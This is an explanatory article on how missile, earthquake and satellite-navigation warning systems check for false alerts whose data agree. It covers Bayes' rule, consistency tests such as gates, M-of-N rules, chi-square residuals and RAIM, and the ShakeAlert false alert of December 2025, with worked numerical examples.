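# How automated early-warning systems are checked against false alerts that look consistent

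## How an alert is produced and why a false one can look consistent

An early-warning system combines sensors, software and people to detect a dangerous event and notify those who must act before it arrives. Governments operate such systems for missile attacks, earthquakes and tsunamis. Aircraft that navigate by satellite carry a related monitor that alerts the crew when the computed position is no longer safe to use. All of these systems produce false alarms, which are alerts for an event that did not happen or was not the kind reported. Operators can usually dismiss a false alarm because something in the data does not fit, such as a sensor that should have responded but did not, or two displays that disagree. Occasionally, however, several readings, repeated detections or separate sensors all indicate the same event, and the event is not real. Such an alert is hard to check because the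 data lack the disagreement that usually reveals an error.

The US missile-warning system is a good example of how an alert is produced, because the stakes are extreme and several official documents about it are public.

### From sensor to decision-maker

In 1980 two US senators investigated two false missile alerts from that June. Their report, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), divided the system into sensors that detect a launch, computer centres and communication links that analyse and distribute the data, and command posts where officers judge what the data mean. The equipment has changed a good deal since then. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Defense Department is replacing many elements of the wider nuclear command and communications network, which some estimates put at 250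 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

Strategic Instruction 534-16 describes the procedures more fully. US Strategic Command, which is in charge of nuclear forces, issued the 111-page document in September 2011 and released it with redactions in 2018. Hayes (2026) examines it in detail in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* ("NUDET" means nuclear detonation). He cautions that a newer text may have superseded it, but thinks the main aims and basic architecture remain relevant.

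Strategic Command distinguishes three roles in warning. Detection means picking out an event of interest, such as a missile launch or a nuclear explosion, from known satellites and noise such as aurora, solar glare or interference. Discrimination means analysing the event's characteristics, such as its location and direction of travel, to determine whether it threatens US interests. Notification means sending the results to command centres, by computer link or by voice, so that they know who has launched what, when and where.

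Next, a designated commander must assess whether an attack is under way. For North America, this is the commander of NORAD, the joint US and Canadian aerospace warning command. Regional commanders report on attacks within their own areas, and Strategic Command takes over the assessment if the responsible command cannot make one.

Officers have only minutes to check an alert, because a real attack would arrive so quickly. As Hart and Goldwater described it, infrared satellites detect the heat of the burning rocket motors shortly after launch. Coastal radars then pick up missiles from submarines within minutes, and radars in the far north pick up intercontinental missiles several minutes later. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive. A submarine's missile can take much less, and could destroy many of the radars and command posts needed for the later stages of checking.

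In 1980, command posts held a formal conference at one of three levels when the data were ambiguous or threatening. A missile display conference brought together duty officers to evaluate a detection. A threat assessment conference added senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the President, but nobody had ever convened one. In 1979 there were 1,544 routine missile display conferences and another 78 to evaluate possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 to evaluate possible threats. The detections were usually dismissed, and only four cases in those eighteen months reached a threat assessment conference.

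These figures do not directly give the number of false alarms. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a Naval Postgraduate School thesis, criticised earlier researchers for counting every conference on a possible threat as a false alarm. Their method gave dozens of false alarms a year, whereas Marsh put NORAD's total for 1978 to 1980 at six. She also gave innocent explanations for the growing number of conferences: more sensitive sensors had come into service, the Soviet Union was testing more missiles, and the Joint Chiefs had revised the criteria for calling a conference.

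### Thresholds and the price of a miss

A warning satellite measures infrared light, and the system compares the measurement with signatures from past launches. Other phenomena in the atmosphere and on the ground, such as reflections and fires, can produce similar signatures, so people must set a threshold for how close a match has to be to trigger an alert. A threshold low enough to catch faint or unusual launches also lets through more fires and reflections, and raising it to exclude them means missing some launches.

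Hart and Goldwater called this balance a continuing problem. Marsh wrote that a country deciding whether to retaliate wants neither to fail to respond to a real attack nor to strike back at an imaginary one, and that it cannot make one error less likely without making the other more likely. That is true of a given sensor with given data, but a better sensor or the right kind of additional evidence can reduce both errors at once. This is the reason to check an alert rather than only move the threshold. No setting gets rid of false alarms entirely. Strategic Command concedes that each warning role has an adjustable rate of anomalous reports, and that the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

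The instruction sets the balance between speed and certainty differently for theatre and strategic warning. Theatre warning alerts forces in a region to shorter-range missiles. Because these missiles arrive so quickly, theatre commanders have adopted what the military calls, slightly misleadingly, "assured" warning, which puts the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one and accepts more false reports as a result. Strategic warning, which supports decisions about nuclear war, has to be unambiguous as well as timely because there is "little room for error".

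USSTRATCOM's *Theater Event Systems (TES) Architecture and Operations* (2004), an older directive, shows how the theatre policy works at the console. Operators had to review each event report for validity before releasing it. If they released a false one, they sent a cancellation and announced it on the voice network. The directive classed failing to release a report of a real missile that met the criteria as "mission failure". In peacetime an operator had to take two separate actions to send a warning, such as pressing the release button twice, but in a crisis or in wartime the site commander could reduce that to one. Requiring two actions guards against accidental release, but not against an operator who believes a false reading, because the same person takes both actions.

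Hayes is sceptical of the other half of the scheme. He argues that real-world information is normally degraded, so a system designed on the assumption that information will be unambiguous relies on something often misleading, if not delusional. His criticism is stronger if "unambiguous" describes what the sensors deliver than if it describes a standard officers must meet before they pass a warning upward. In the second case, officers would still need a method of meeting the standard. The two kinds of warning are also less separate than the two policies suggest. Hayes points out that the same satellites and ground station supply both theatre and strategic warning, so bad data there could affect both.

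### Base rates and Bayes' rule

A false-alarm rate does not by itself tell anyone how far to believe an alert. For that one also needs the base rate, or prior probability: how probable the event was before the alert came in. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(event | alert) = P(alert | event) × P(event) / [P(alert | event) × P(event) + P(alert | no event) × P(no event)]

The vertical bar means "given". The left-hand side is the probability that the event is real given that the alert has sounded.

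Suppose the event has a prior probability of one in a million on any one check. The sensor always detects the event when it is present, and gives a false alarm once in every 100 checks when it is absent. A million checks will then produce, on average, one true alert and about 10,000 false ones, so the probability of the event after a single alert is only about one in 10,000. Reading the one per cent false-alarm rate as a 99 per cent chance that the alert is true would overstate that probability by a factor of nearly 10,000.

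The same calculation is shorter using odds. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the event is real than if it is not. Here it is 1 divided by 0.01, or 100. Multiplying the odds before the alert by this ratio gives the odds after it, so one to a million becomes one to 10,000. The alert is strong evidence because it raises the odds a hundredfold, but the event remains unlikely because it was very unlikely to begin with.

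Whether one chance in 10,000 justifies action depends on the action. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* treats the decision to warn as a balance between false positives and false negatives, weighing the probability and consequences of each. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* turns a similar idea into a likelihood-ratio test that uses a prior, a detection probability and a false-alarm probability. In the example, a response is worthwhile only if failing to respond to a real event would do at least 10,000 times as much harm as responding to a false one. Sending bomber crews to start their engines might meet that condition, but launching nuclear missiles would not, because a launch in response to a false alarm would start the war that the alarm wrongly reported.

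This also explains the theatre policy. In the middle of a regional war hundreds of missiles may fly in a day, as Hayes notes, against perhaps six to twenty during a quiet shift at the US satellite-warning base in Colorado. If the prior is one in 100 instead of one in a million, the same alert from the same sensor has a probability of about one half of being real. Taking cover, the usual response, also does little harm if the alert is false. A theatre commander can therefore tolerate a higher rate of false reports than would be acceptable in warnings to the President.

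The numbers in the example are illustrative, and nobody has good ones for nuclear attack. Baum, de Neufville and Barrett note in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* that the probability of nuclear war has had little scholarly attention. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* treats these probabilities as degrees of belief and warns that they may be imprecise and based on thin evidence. The general point holds even if the figures are quite imprecise. If the prior were a hundred times higher, at one in 10,000, a single alert would still leave only about a one per cent chance that the event is real.

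### When the parts of a false alert agree

The obvious response to a weak alert is to look for more evidence, such as another detection, another satellite, or the same warning on another display. Under Bayes' rule, each new reading multiplies the odds of an attack by its likelihood ratio, which depends on how probable that reading would be if there were no attack, *given the readings already in hand*. If whatever caused the first false reading was bound to cause the next one too, the next reading was equally certain whether or not there was an attack, so its likelihood ratio is one. The probability of an attack therefore stays at one in 10,000, even after ten such readings.

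A consistent false alert is a false alarm whose supporting data agree with one another and pass the system's routine checks. Strategic Command's procedures address the simpler, related problem of duplicate reports. A sensor report may travel to the processing centre both by a fast link and by a slower one that should survive an attack, and the software discards the second copy so that one report does not count as two. If an operator releases reports of one missile under two track numbers, the unit must cancel one of the numbers at once. Software and staff can catch these duplicates because the messages visibly describe the same thing, but repetition is harder to catch when it looks like separate evidence.

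Strategic Command's definitions show how easily a report that passes the checks can be treated as true. In 2004, USSTRATCOM defined a valid event as any reported event that met the release criteria, and a false report as one that did not meet the criteria *and* did not occur. Read literally, this made a report of a nonexistent missile valid if the data met the criteria. Under the 2011 text, a report is false if it fails the criteria *or* the event did not occur, so the definition now covers false alerts that look consistent.

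Random noise usually produces an inconsistent alert, as in the false alert of 3 June 1980. At about 2:26 a.m., a display at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers, showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. The duty controller ordered bomber crews to their aircraft to start engines. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's command post received its own indications of submarine missiles. Hart and Goldwater traced the false indications to a faulty chip in the equipment that assembled NORAD's outgoing messages. The chip was randomly replacing zeros with 2s in the fields that gave the number of missiles.

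Officers at every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers didn't follow a pattern that an attack would produce, and different posts had different numbers. Hart and Goldwater found this reassuring, which was reasonable, but the officers could make the last two observations only because the fault was random. If the chip had written the same plausible figures into every message, the displays fed by NORAD would have agreed, and the officers would have had to rely on data that came directly from the sensors.

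A person can also send a false alert without any false data. In January 2018, an emergency officer in Hawaii mistook a drill for a real attack and sent a live missile warning, which no second person had to approve (McGinnis, 2018, *Hawaii False Missile Alert*). Since there are no sensor readings to examine in such a case, the remedy is to require a second person's approval and label the software more clearly.

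A real but harmless event can also be mistaken for an attack. On 3 October 1979 a radar at Mount Hebo, in Oregon, picked up a spent rocket body in a low and decaying orbit, and the system generated a false report of a launch and an impact. In March 1980 the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles from the area of the Kuril Islands in a training exercise, and the predicted danger area for one of them looked unusual enough to prompt a threat assessment conference. In both cases the radar or satellite had detected a real object, and the mistake came at the discrimination stage, in judging what the object was or where it was going. A second sensor would have confirmed that the object was there without correcting the misjudgement. Officers faced with a misread rocket need to know what kind of object it is, whereas in a consistent false alert there is no such object. The boundary between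 the two is not perfectly sharp, because natural phenomena can also imitate a launch.

Consistent false alerts come from three sources. One is a condition in the world that affects several readings or sensors at once. For example, sunlight reflected off high clouds caused the Soviet satellite alert of 1983. In such a case, the readings may agree because each measures the light accurately, even though the light does not come from a missile.

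A shared fault in the equipment can also make a false alert look consistent. Data from many sensors pass through a few processors and links, and an error at one of these points can appear on every display further along. In 1980 the satellites and the newer coastal radars sent data directly to all four main command posts as well as through NORAD, so officers could compare the two. The other warning radars sent data only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. An error in that analysis could have reached three other posts in identical form, so their matching displays would not have been independent evidence of an attack.

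The remaining source of false alerts is false input data. The sensors may be idle and the computers working correctly, but the data describe an attack that is not happening because someone has fed in an exercise, replayed a recording or forged a signal. Such data can be more coherent than real data, since people who write attack scenarios take care to make the parts fit together. Simulated data caused NORAD's false alert of November 1979. The risk comes partly from good training practice. Under the 2004 theatre directive, units had to run exercises on operational hardware and software as far as possible, while keeping exercise data separate and clearly identified. If the label is lost, the content of a well-made exercise may not show that it is an exercise.

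The source of a false alert determines which checks might catch it. If sunlight causes a false detection by a satellite, radar data can expose the error. Radar is of little use if the false data enter through the computer that combines the satellite and radar reports.

### Two meanings of verification

"Verification" is used in two senses, one of which is checking a single alert while there is still time to act on it. In theatre warning, staff at the Missile Warning Center do this. They must decide within minutes, from whatever evidence has arrived, whether the data are false or real, and tell the forces concerned.

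The other job is testing the system itself, over months or years. Strategic Command measures theatre warning against ten criteria of effectiveness, which it has redacted from the public text, and has boards that control changes to equipment and procedures. This kind of testing produces the detection and false-alarm rates needed for Bayes' rule. A low false-alarm rate over many years does not show that today's alert is real, and correctly dismissing one alert gives little information about the next. Long-term testing also requires records of false alerts. NORAD spokesmen told Hart and Goldwater that its computers and communications equipment produced false messages perhaps two or three times a year, but nobody had kept records of them before June 1980.

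## Consistency tests and what they cannot detect

Software usually runs several consistency tests on the data before an alert reaches an officer or the public. These tests compare a new reading with earlier readings, or with readings from other sensors, and reject data that disagree by more than ordinary measurement error would explain. Radar tracking, earthquake warning and satellite navigation all use versions of the same few tests, which are good at removing random noise and the output of a single faulty sensor. None of the tests can compare the data with the true state of the world, because the system has no other information about it.

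### Gates and repeated detections

Tracking software usually begins with a gate. Once a radar has followed an object for a few scans, the software predicts where the object should be at the next scan, and adds a new reading to the track only if it falls close enough to the prediction. How close depends on the uncertainty in both. For a single quantity such as range, the software computes

d² = (reading − prediction)² / (variance of prediction + variance of reading)

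and admits the reading if d² is below a set limit. The variance is the square of the typical error. Suppose the predicted range is 100 km with a typical error of 3 km, and the radar's own typical error is 4 km, so that the variances add up to 25. A reading of 110 km gives a d² of 4, and a reading of 120 km gives 16. A limit of 6.63 admits 99 per cent of genuine readings if the errors follow the usual bell curve, so the software would keep the reading of 110 km and reject the other.

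The prediction a gate uses comes from earlier readings. If false readings started the track, the gate will admit later readings that continue it and may reject correct ones that contradict it. A gate therefore helps keep false readings out of a good track, but readings that pass it are poor evidence that the tracked object exists.

To decide whether to declare an object at all, many systems use an M-of-N rule, which requires M detections in N consecutive scans. The sensor in the earlier Bayes example gave a false detection once in every 100 checks. Suppose it also misses a real object one time in ten, and that the rule requires three detections in five scans. The probability of meeting the rule is

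P(at least 3 of 5) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

where p is the probability of a detection on any one scan. With no object present, p is 0.01 and the result is about 0.00001. With a real object, p is 0.9 and the result is about 0.991. The rule thus cuts false alarms from one in 100 to about one in 100,000, and it also cuts misses from one in ten to less than one in 100. If the prior probability is one in a million, an alert that meets the rule has about one chance in eleven of being real, compared with one in 10,000 after a single detection.

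The formula holds only if a false detection on one scan does not make another more likely on the next. Suppose a lasting condition, such as the sunlit cloud that caused the Soviet alert of 1983, is present in one of every 1,000 sets of five scans and triggers the sensor on every scan in the set. The true rate of false alarms is then about one in 1,000, a hundred times the calculated rate, and the probability that an alert is real drops from one in eleven to about one in 1,000. A stricter rule requiring five detections out of five would reduce the random false alarms to one in ten billion, but it would not reduce the false alarms from the cloud, and the system would miss about four real objects in ten.

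### Residuals and the chi-square test

When several sensors measure the same thing at once, software can compare them by first finding the estimate that best fits all their readings. It then calculates each sensor's residual, which is the difference between the sensor's actual reading and the reading expected from that estimate. The software divides each residual by the sensor's typical error, squares the results and adds them up. It compares the total with a threshold from the chi-square distribution, which describes how large such a total tends to be when the only errors are random ones of the expected size. The threshold depends on the degrees of freedom, which is the number of readings minus the number of unknown quantities the software estimated from them.

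Suppose three sensors, each with a typical error of one unit, measure a position whose true value is 10. They report 10.2, 9.9 and 17.0. The best estimate is the average, 12.37, and the residuals are −2.17, −2.47 and 4.63. Their squares add up to about 32.2. Three readings and one unknown leave two degrees of freedom, for which working sensors exceed a threshold of 5.99 only 5 per cent of the time. The sum is well above that threshold, so the software correctly rejects the set.

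Now suppose the sensors report 17.1, 16.8 and 17.0. The average is 16.97, the residuals are 0.13, −0.17 and 0.03, and the total is about 0.05. The set passes easily although every reading is wrong by about seven units. Two further sets of readings make the pattern clearer:

| Readings (true value 10) | Best estimate | Test statistic | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.1, 9.8, 10.0 | 9.97 | 0.05 | Passes; all three are right |
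| 10.2, 9.9, 17.0 | 12.37 | 32.2 | Fails; one is wrong |
| 17.1, 16.8, 10.0 | 14.63 | 32.2 | Fails; two are wrong |
| 17.1, 16.8, 17.0 | 16.97 | 0.05 | Passes; all three are wrong |

The statistic is the same when all the sensors are right as when all are wrong by seven units, so no threshold could separate the two cases. Adding a lower limit to catch readings that agree suspiciously well would not help, because it would reject both sets. The set with two wrong readings is in some ways worse than the set with three. The test correctly detects a problem, but software that discards the reading with the largest residual will discard 10.0, the only correct one, leaving two sensors that agree on about 17.

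The general result takes only a few lines of algebra. Write the readings as

z = Hx + e + b

where x is the unknown state, H is the measurement model (which gives the readings that each state would produce), e is random error and b is any other error. If the sensors are equally precise, the least-squares residuals are

r = [I − H(HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ](e + b)

where I is the identity matrix. The matrix in square brackets removes anything that has the form H times a state. If b = Hc for some c, then b disappears from the residuals completely, and the best estimate moves by c. In the example, H is a column of three ones and c is seven.

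An error that fits the measurement model leaves the residuals unchanged, because the readings are exactly those that a different true state would have produced. This holds for any number of sensors, whether the error comes from a fault or from deliberate deception. Passing the test is therefore equally likely under the true state and the false one, which in Bayes' rule is a likelihood ratio of one.

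Most real errors fit the model only in part, and only the part that does not fit adds to the residuals. A test can detect that part only if it is large enough to stand out from random error. If one of the three sensors is wrong by two units and the others are sound, the statistic averages about 4.7, which is below the threshold. More sensors, or more precise ones, make the part that does not fit easier to detect. To detect the part that fits, a system needs a measurement that the same error does not shift consistently with the others.

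### Integrity monitoring in satellite navigation

Aviation has used residual tests of this kind, called receiver autonomous integrity monitoring (RAIM), since the 1990s. A receiver calculates its distance to each satellite from the time the signal takes to arrive. Because the receiver's clock is not accurate enough, it has to solve for four unknowns: three position coordinates and the clock error.

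A satellite navigation receiver solves for four unknowns: its three position coordinates and its clock error. With only four satellites, some solution will fit the four measured distances exactly, whatever errors they contain, so the residuals are zero and a consistency test cannot detect the errors. With a fifth satellite, if one signal is badly wrong, the five distances will generally not fit any single solution, and the receiver can warn the crew.

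With only five satellites, the receiver cannot tell which signal is faulty. If it leaves out any one satellite, the remaining four fit perfectly, so all five look equally likely to be faulty. With six, it can leave out each satellite in turn and test the other five. Those five agree if the faulty satellite is the one left out, and generally disagree otherwise because they still include the fault. Detecting a fault therefore takes at least five satellites, and excluding it takes at least six. The three sensors in the earlier example follow the same logic with one unknown instead of four. Two readings are enough to show a disagreement, but a third is needed to show which reading is the odd one out.

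The satellites' positions matter as well as their number. A satellite that is alone in its part of the sky strongly influences the computed position. If its signal is wrong, the computed position moves a long way towards the error, and the residuals stay small. The receiver therefore calculates a protection level, a distance set so that there should be only a specified, very small probability of a larger position error occurring undetected. It compares this distance with an alert limit for the phase of flight, typically two nautical miles en route and 0.3 on a non-precision approach, in which the aircraft has no vertical guidance. If the protection level is larger than the limit, the receiver reports that integrity monitoring is unavailable, even though it has found no fault. Designers of other warning systems could usefully copy RAIM in reporting this situation separately, because passing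 a test means little if the test could not reliably detect a fault.

Like any other residual test, RAIM cannot detect errors that leave the residuals unchanged. Some of these errors are harmless to a pilot. If every measured distance is too long by the same amount, the excess is absorbed into the receiver's estimate of its clock error, and the computed position stays the same. But if the errors match those that a different position would produce, the computed position is wrong. Basic RAIM excludes such cases by assumption because its guarantee covers only one faulty satellite at a time, which is reasonable when faults are rare and separate. Advanced RAIM, a newer design that uses more than one satellite constellation, assigns probabilities to faults that affect several satellites or a whole constellation. This gives better protection, though how much better depends on the accuracy of those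 probabilities.

### The ShakeAlert false alert of 4 December 2025

Earthquake warning systems provide a public example of what happens when several stations are wrong together. The US Geological Survey (USGS) and its partners operate ShakeAlert, which warns people in California, Oregon and Washington of earthquakes that have already begun. It detects P-waves, which travel ahead of the more damaging waves. About 1,400 seismic stations contribute data, according to *ShakeAlert® Version 3, Expected Performance in Large Earthquakes* (McGuire, Ulberg and colleagues, 2025). Where stations are dense, the first alert usually goes out four to six seconds after a shallow earthquake starts.

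Just after 8:07 a.m. Pacific time on 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake about 23 km east of Carson City, Nevada, but no earthquake had occurred. Phones received the alert as far away as San Francisco. USGS's *Post-ShakeAlert® Message Summary* (2025), created five minutes later, lists five stations as the basis for the final message and gives the magnitude as 5.9 from the first estimate to the last.

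USGS's *ShakeAlert® System Algorithms* describes the rules for combining stations. The EPIC program, which almost always makes the first detection, needs P-wave triggers from at least four stations, and 40 per cent of the stations nearby must have triggered. A second program, FinDer, uses the strength of the shaking and needs at least four neighbouring stations to record ground acceleration above a set level. Another module then combines the estimates.

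These are M-of-N rules applied across a map instead of over time. The 40 per cent rule, one of EPIC's two conditions, counts nearby stations that have not triggered as evidence against an earthquake. Five triggers satisfy it when twelve or fewer stations count as nearby, so it is easier to meet by accident where stations are sparse. The number of stations also limits what a residual test could do. EPIC has to find a latitude, a longitude and a starting time, so four arrival times leave one spare measurement, as five satellites do for a RAIM receiver.

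USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (13 January 2026) gives the fullest public explanation of the failure, based on a preliminary analysis. Three of the five seismometers produced false readings because communications between Reno and the data processing centres malfunctioned. The fourth seismometer itself malfunctioned. The fifth, in a built-up area, triggered on local noise, which is common at urban stations but rarely strong enough to matter.

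The count of five therefore overstated the evidence. If one communications fault caused all three Reno readings, as the description suggests, that fault and either of the other two problems were enough to produce four triggers. A rule that seems to require four simultaneous failures before it issues a false alert could in practice need only two.

It is less clear how closely the false readings resembled those from an earthquake. USGS has not given the residuals, and the readings could have passed without fitting closely. EPIC can use as little as half a second of data from a station, and with so little data from so few stations, many patterns of error will look roughly like an earthquake somewhere. McGuire and colleagues explain that EPIC also gives more weight to the stations with the most data, so one or two of the first four can dominate the magnitude estimate, which makes it more sensitive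 to a station with unusually large readings. The incident is probably better described as false data passing a loose test than as a perfect example of the blind spot, and a tighter test might have caught it.

Early accounts gave a slightly different cause. Christie Rowe, director of the Nevada Seismological Laboratory, said preliminary findings pointed to a faulty power system at one station, according to Graff's *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent* (2025). Angie Lux, a scientist at the Berkeley laboratory that helps run ShakeAlert, told Graff that the station had caused data transmission problems and that the system should have discarded the bad data but did not. The USGS notice does not mention the power supply. The two accounts are compatible if the power fault disrupted the communications link, but USGS has not confirmed that.

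### Which safeguards failed

USGS says its software had safeguards against signals of this kind but that they "proved insufficient". It does not name those safeguards, but the published design shows why several other parts of the system gave little protection.

One consistency test is ShakeAlert's alert pause, which restricts alerts to within 100 km of the epicentre for the first five seconds because early magnitude estimates tend to be too high. In May 2023 the first estimate for an earthquake near Prattville, California, was 6.4, but it fell to 5.5 within five seconds, and the pause kept an unnecessary alert from reaching Sacramento. As McGuire and colleagues describe it, the pause gives the system time to correct its estimate of an earthquake's size but includes no separate step for checking that there is an earthquake. On 4 December the estimate stayed at 5.9, so nothing stopped the alert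 from spreading after five seconds.

Agreement between EPIC and FinDer would not have added much assurance either. To decide whether the two programs have found the same earthquake, ShakeAlert checks that each has at least three stations within 50 km of a station used by the other, with peak shaking at similar times. This prevents the system from reporting one earthquake as two, but the programs are still not independent, because the same bad stations could cause errors in both. A third program, GFAST-PGD, uses satellite positioning data that arrive through largely separate communications, but it contributes only when the combined magnitude is at least 6.0 and its own estimate is at least 7.0, so it was not used to assess a reported magnitude of 5.9.

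The obvious remedy is to wait for data from more stations, but waiting shortens the warning. The message summary predicted that shaking would reach Carson City about seven seconds after the message and Reno after about twelve. If the earthquake had been real, five more seconds of checking would have left Carson City with about two seconds' warning, less than the five to fifteen seconds that McGuire and colleagues estimate people need to drop, cover and hold on. The alert to San Francisco, several times farther away, could have waited much longer with little harm. A stricter test for distant places than for nearby ones would therefore make sense, and the existing alert pause is a natural time to apply it.

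Rowe has defended a low threshold for issuing alerts. In June 2026, an alert for a real magnitude 5.6 earthquake near Willits, California, reached Reno because the initial magnitude was too high. Rowe said afterwards that she would rather receive an alert and feel nothing than miss one that mattered, as Palma reported in *Unexpected earthquake alert reached Northern Nevadans* (2026). As in theatre missile warning, false alerts are easier to tolerate when the usual response is to take cover. The argument is weaker for automated responses such as slowing trains.

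### ShakeAlert's record and the changes since

The false alert stands out because ShakeAlert's earlier record was good. *Status and performance of the ShakeAlert® earthquake early warning system* (Lux, Smith and colleagues, 2024) covers October 2019 to September 2023. In that period the system created 95 events of magnitude 4.5 or more, the threshold for public alerts, and 94 came from real earthquakes. Seven counted as "false" under an internal definition because the catalogue had no matching earthquake within 100 km and 30 seconds, but six of those were real earthquakes that the system had located badly. The system also failed to produce a solution for four earthquakes above the threshold and placed three others more than 100 km from their true locations.

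A tally for California alone, up to August 2024, lists 106 true alerts, 3 false and 8 missed. *CEEWS*, Marty's presentation on the state's warning system, explains that all three false alerts were again real earthquakes with poor locations. Angie Lux told Graff that the December alert was the first the system had sent by mistake since 2019. This seems to conflict with the one event out of 95 that had no earthquake behind it. Most likely, the earlier event never led to a warning on anyone's phone, since the study counts events the system created, not alerts people received.

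Seismologists had nevertheless already seen both main causes of consistent false alerts. One is a distant earthquake that looks like a local one. On 30 May 2015, a very deep magnitude 7.8 earthquake in Japan sent P-waves that reached stations throughout California at almost the same moment. *ElarmS Earthquake Early Warning System Updates and Performance* reports that EPIC's predecessor produced five false detections from them within a minute. Every seismometer had measured the ground motion correctly, but the software fitted their readings to a model that included only local earthquakes.

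USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*, a list of mistakes in its slower public notification service, describes a similar case from 2012. Software in southern California interpreted a magnitude 7.4 earthquake in Mexico as six local ones. Quality checks held back three of them and released the other three, which analysts cancelled within five minutes. The errata also describe an earlier case like the December failure, in which malfunctioning telemetry around Yellowstone produced many false earthquakes over two days in February 2011, including one of magnitude 4.6. A seismologist identified that report as false within four minutes of its release. A correction within minutes is acceptable for the notification service but too late for an alert meant to arrive seconds before the shaking.

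A warning sign also came a year before the December alert, when a magnitude 7.0 earthquake struck off Cape Mendocino on 5 December 2024. One station produced a spurious trigger, and EPIC included it in its first solution, where it happened to help keep the estimated location accurate. *ShakeAlert Earthquake Early Warning System performance* (Lux, Saunders and colleagues, 2026) lists the handling of spurious triggers among the problems that the earthquake revealed. A record of correct alerts is limited evidence that the tests behind them work, partly because a good final answer can hide a bad input, as it did here.

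In December 2025, five members of Congress asked USGS what safeguards validate anomalous readings before an alert goes out, and whether it was considering further checks (Mullin, Swalwell and colleagues, 2025). The only completed change on public record is that operators temporarily disconnected some Nevada stations from ShakeAlert during the investigation. In January USGS said it was working on changes to how the software recognises and processes false triggers, without lengthening the time to an alert. It does not appear to have published a final cause or a list of finished changes since then. *Implementation of a Machine Learning Classifier* describes a possible improvement that was under trial well before the false alert, a version of EPIC that has run on live data since April 2023 and uses a learned classifier to reduce false triggers from individual stations.

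In March 2026, automated USGS detection reported another group of false earthquakes at several places in California, with magnitudes from 3.2 to 3.8. They set off no loud phone alarms, according to SFist's *Another Technical Glitch Caused False Earthquake Alerts to Go Out* (2026), and they were below the threshold for public alerts. There is no public evidence that they had the same cause as the December alert.

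Testing a repair will be difficult because the failure is rare. *Earthquake Early Warning Testing* (Smith, Graves and McGuire, 2026) describes how ShakeAlert assesses new software. Engineers replay recordings of moderate and large earthquakes, along with a few synthetic ones, then run the software on live data for at least two weeks. The recordings can show whether a stricter test would delay or miss real earthquakes, and the live trial shows how the software handles everyday noise. But if a false alert like the one in December occurs about once in six years, a two-week trial has less than one chance in 100 of including one. Engineers would learn more by replaying the data from 4 December, and variations on them in which different groups of stations fail together.

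## Independent evidence and errors that sensors share

Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence of a real event the more often they would agree when nothing had happened. An analyst has to consider what could make several sensors wrong at once before relying on how many agree, such as the five stations behind the false ShakeAlert warning.

### Independence and redundancy

Two sensors provide independent evidence if an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. For false alarms, the requirement is

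P(A and B alarm | no event) = P(A alarms | no event) × P(B alarms | no event)

A search for shared errors must cover only periods with no event. Over a long record, good sensors will often alarm together because they respond to the same real events, and that correlation is desirable.

Sensors can be independent for one kind of error but not another, so calling them independent means little without specifying which errors. Two infrared satellites with separate electronics will rarely have chip failures at the same time, but sunlight reflecting off the same cloud may cause a false detection in both.

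A redundant system has more sensors, computers or links than it needs, so it can carry on after losing one. Unlike independence, redundancy protects against missing data rather than false data. If two identical satellites send their data through one ground station, the system can keep working after losing either satellite, but an error in the station's software can make both appear to have detected a missile.

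Redundant equipment can fail all at once. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system. Redundancy works best against wear, since parts usually wear out at different times, whereas a design fault is present in every copy from the start. Eckhardt and colleagues, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Software Redundancy as a Strategy for Improving Reliability*, therefore warn against assuming that the gains from duplicating hardware carry over to software.

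Whether spare sensors provide redundancy also depends on the rule for combining their readings. If any one of three sensors can raise the alert, the system still works after losing one or two, but if all three must agree, losing one prevents any alert.

### Three sensors and a common cause

The Bayes example from the first section used a sensor that always detects a real event and gives a false alarm once in every 100 checks. Suppose three such sensors watch for an event with a prior probability of one in a million, and all three sound an alarm on the same check. If their errors are independent, the probability that all three give a false alarm is 0.01³, or one in a million. The likelihood ratio is therefore a million, which raises the probability of the event to about 50 per cent.

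Now suppose that on one check in 10,000 a common cause, such as a reflection or a software fault, triggers all three sensors. The probability of three false alarms becomes about 0.0001 + 0.000001, or 0.000101. The likelihood ratio falls to about 9,900 and the probability of the event to about 1 per cent.

The common cause is a hundred times rarer than each sensor's ordinary false alarms, so it would hardly show in the record of any one sensor. Yet it accounts for 99 of every 100 occasions on which all three are wrong together. Adding more sensors of the same kind does not help much:

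| Sensors, all alarming | Probability of the event if errors are independent | Probability with the common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 50% | 0.98% |
| 4 | 99% | 0.99% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 0.99% |

The last column levels off because there is a ceiling on what agreement can prove. Let q be the probability, when there is no event, that the common cause triggers every sensor, and let p be each sensor's ordinary false-alarm rate. For n sensors,

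P(all n alarm | no event) = q + (1 − q)pⁿ ≥ q

The probability that all n alarm when the event is real cannot exceed 1, so

likelihood ratio ≤ 1/q

This limit does not depend on n or p, so adding sensors, or using sensors with fewer false alarms of their own, can bring the likelihood ratio closer to 1/q but never above it. In the example, the limit is 10,000, and three sensors give a ratio within 1 per cent of it.

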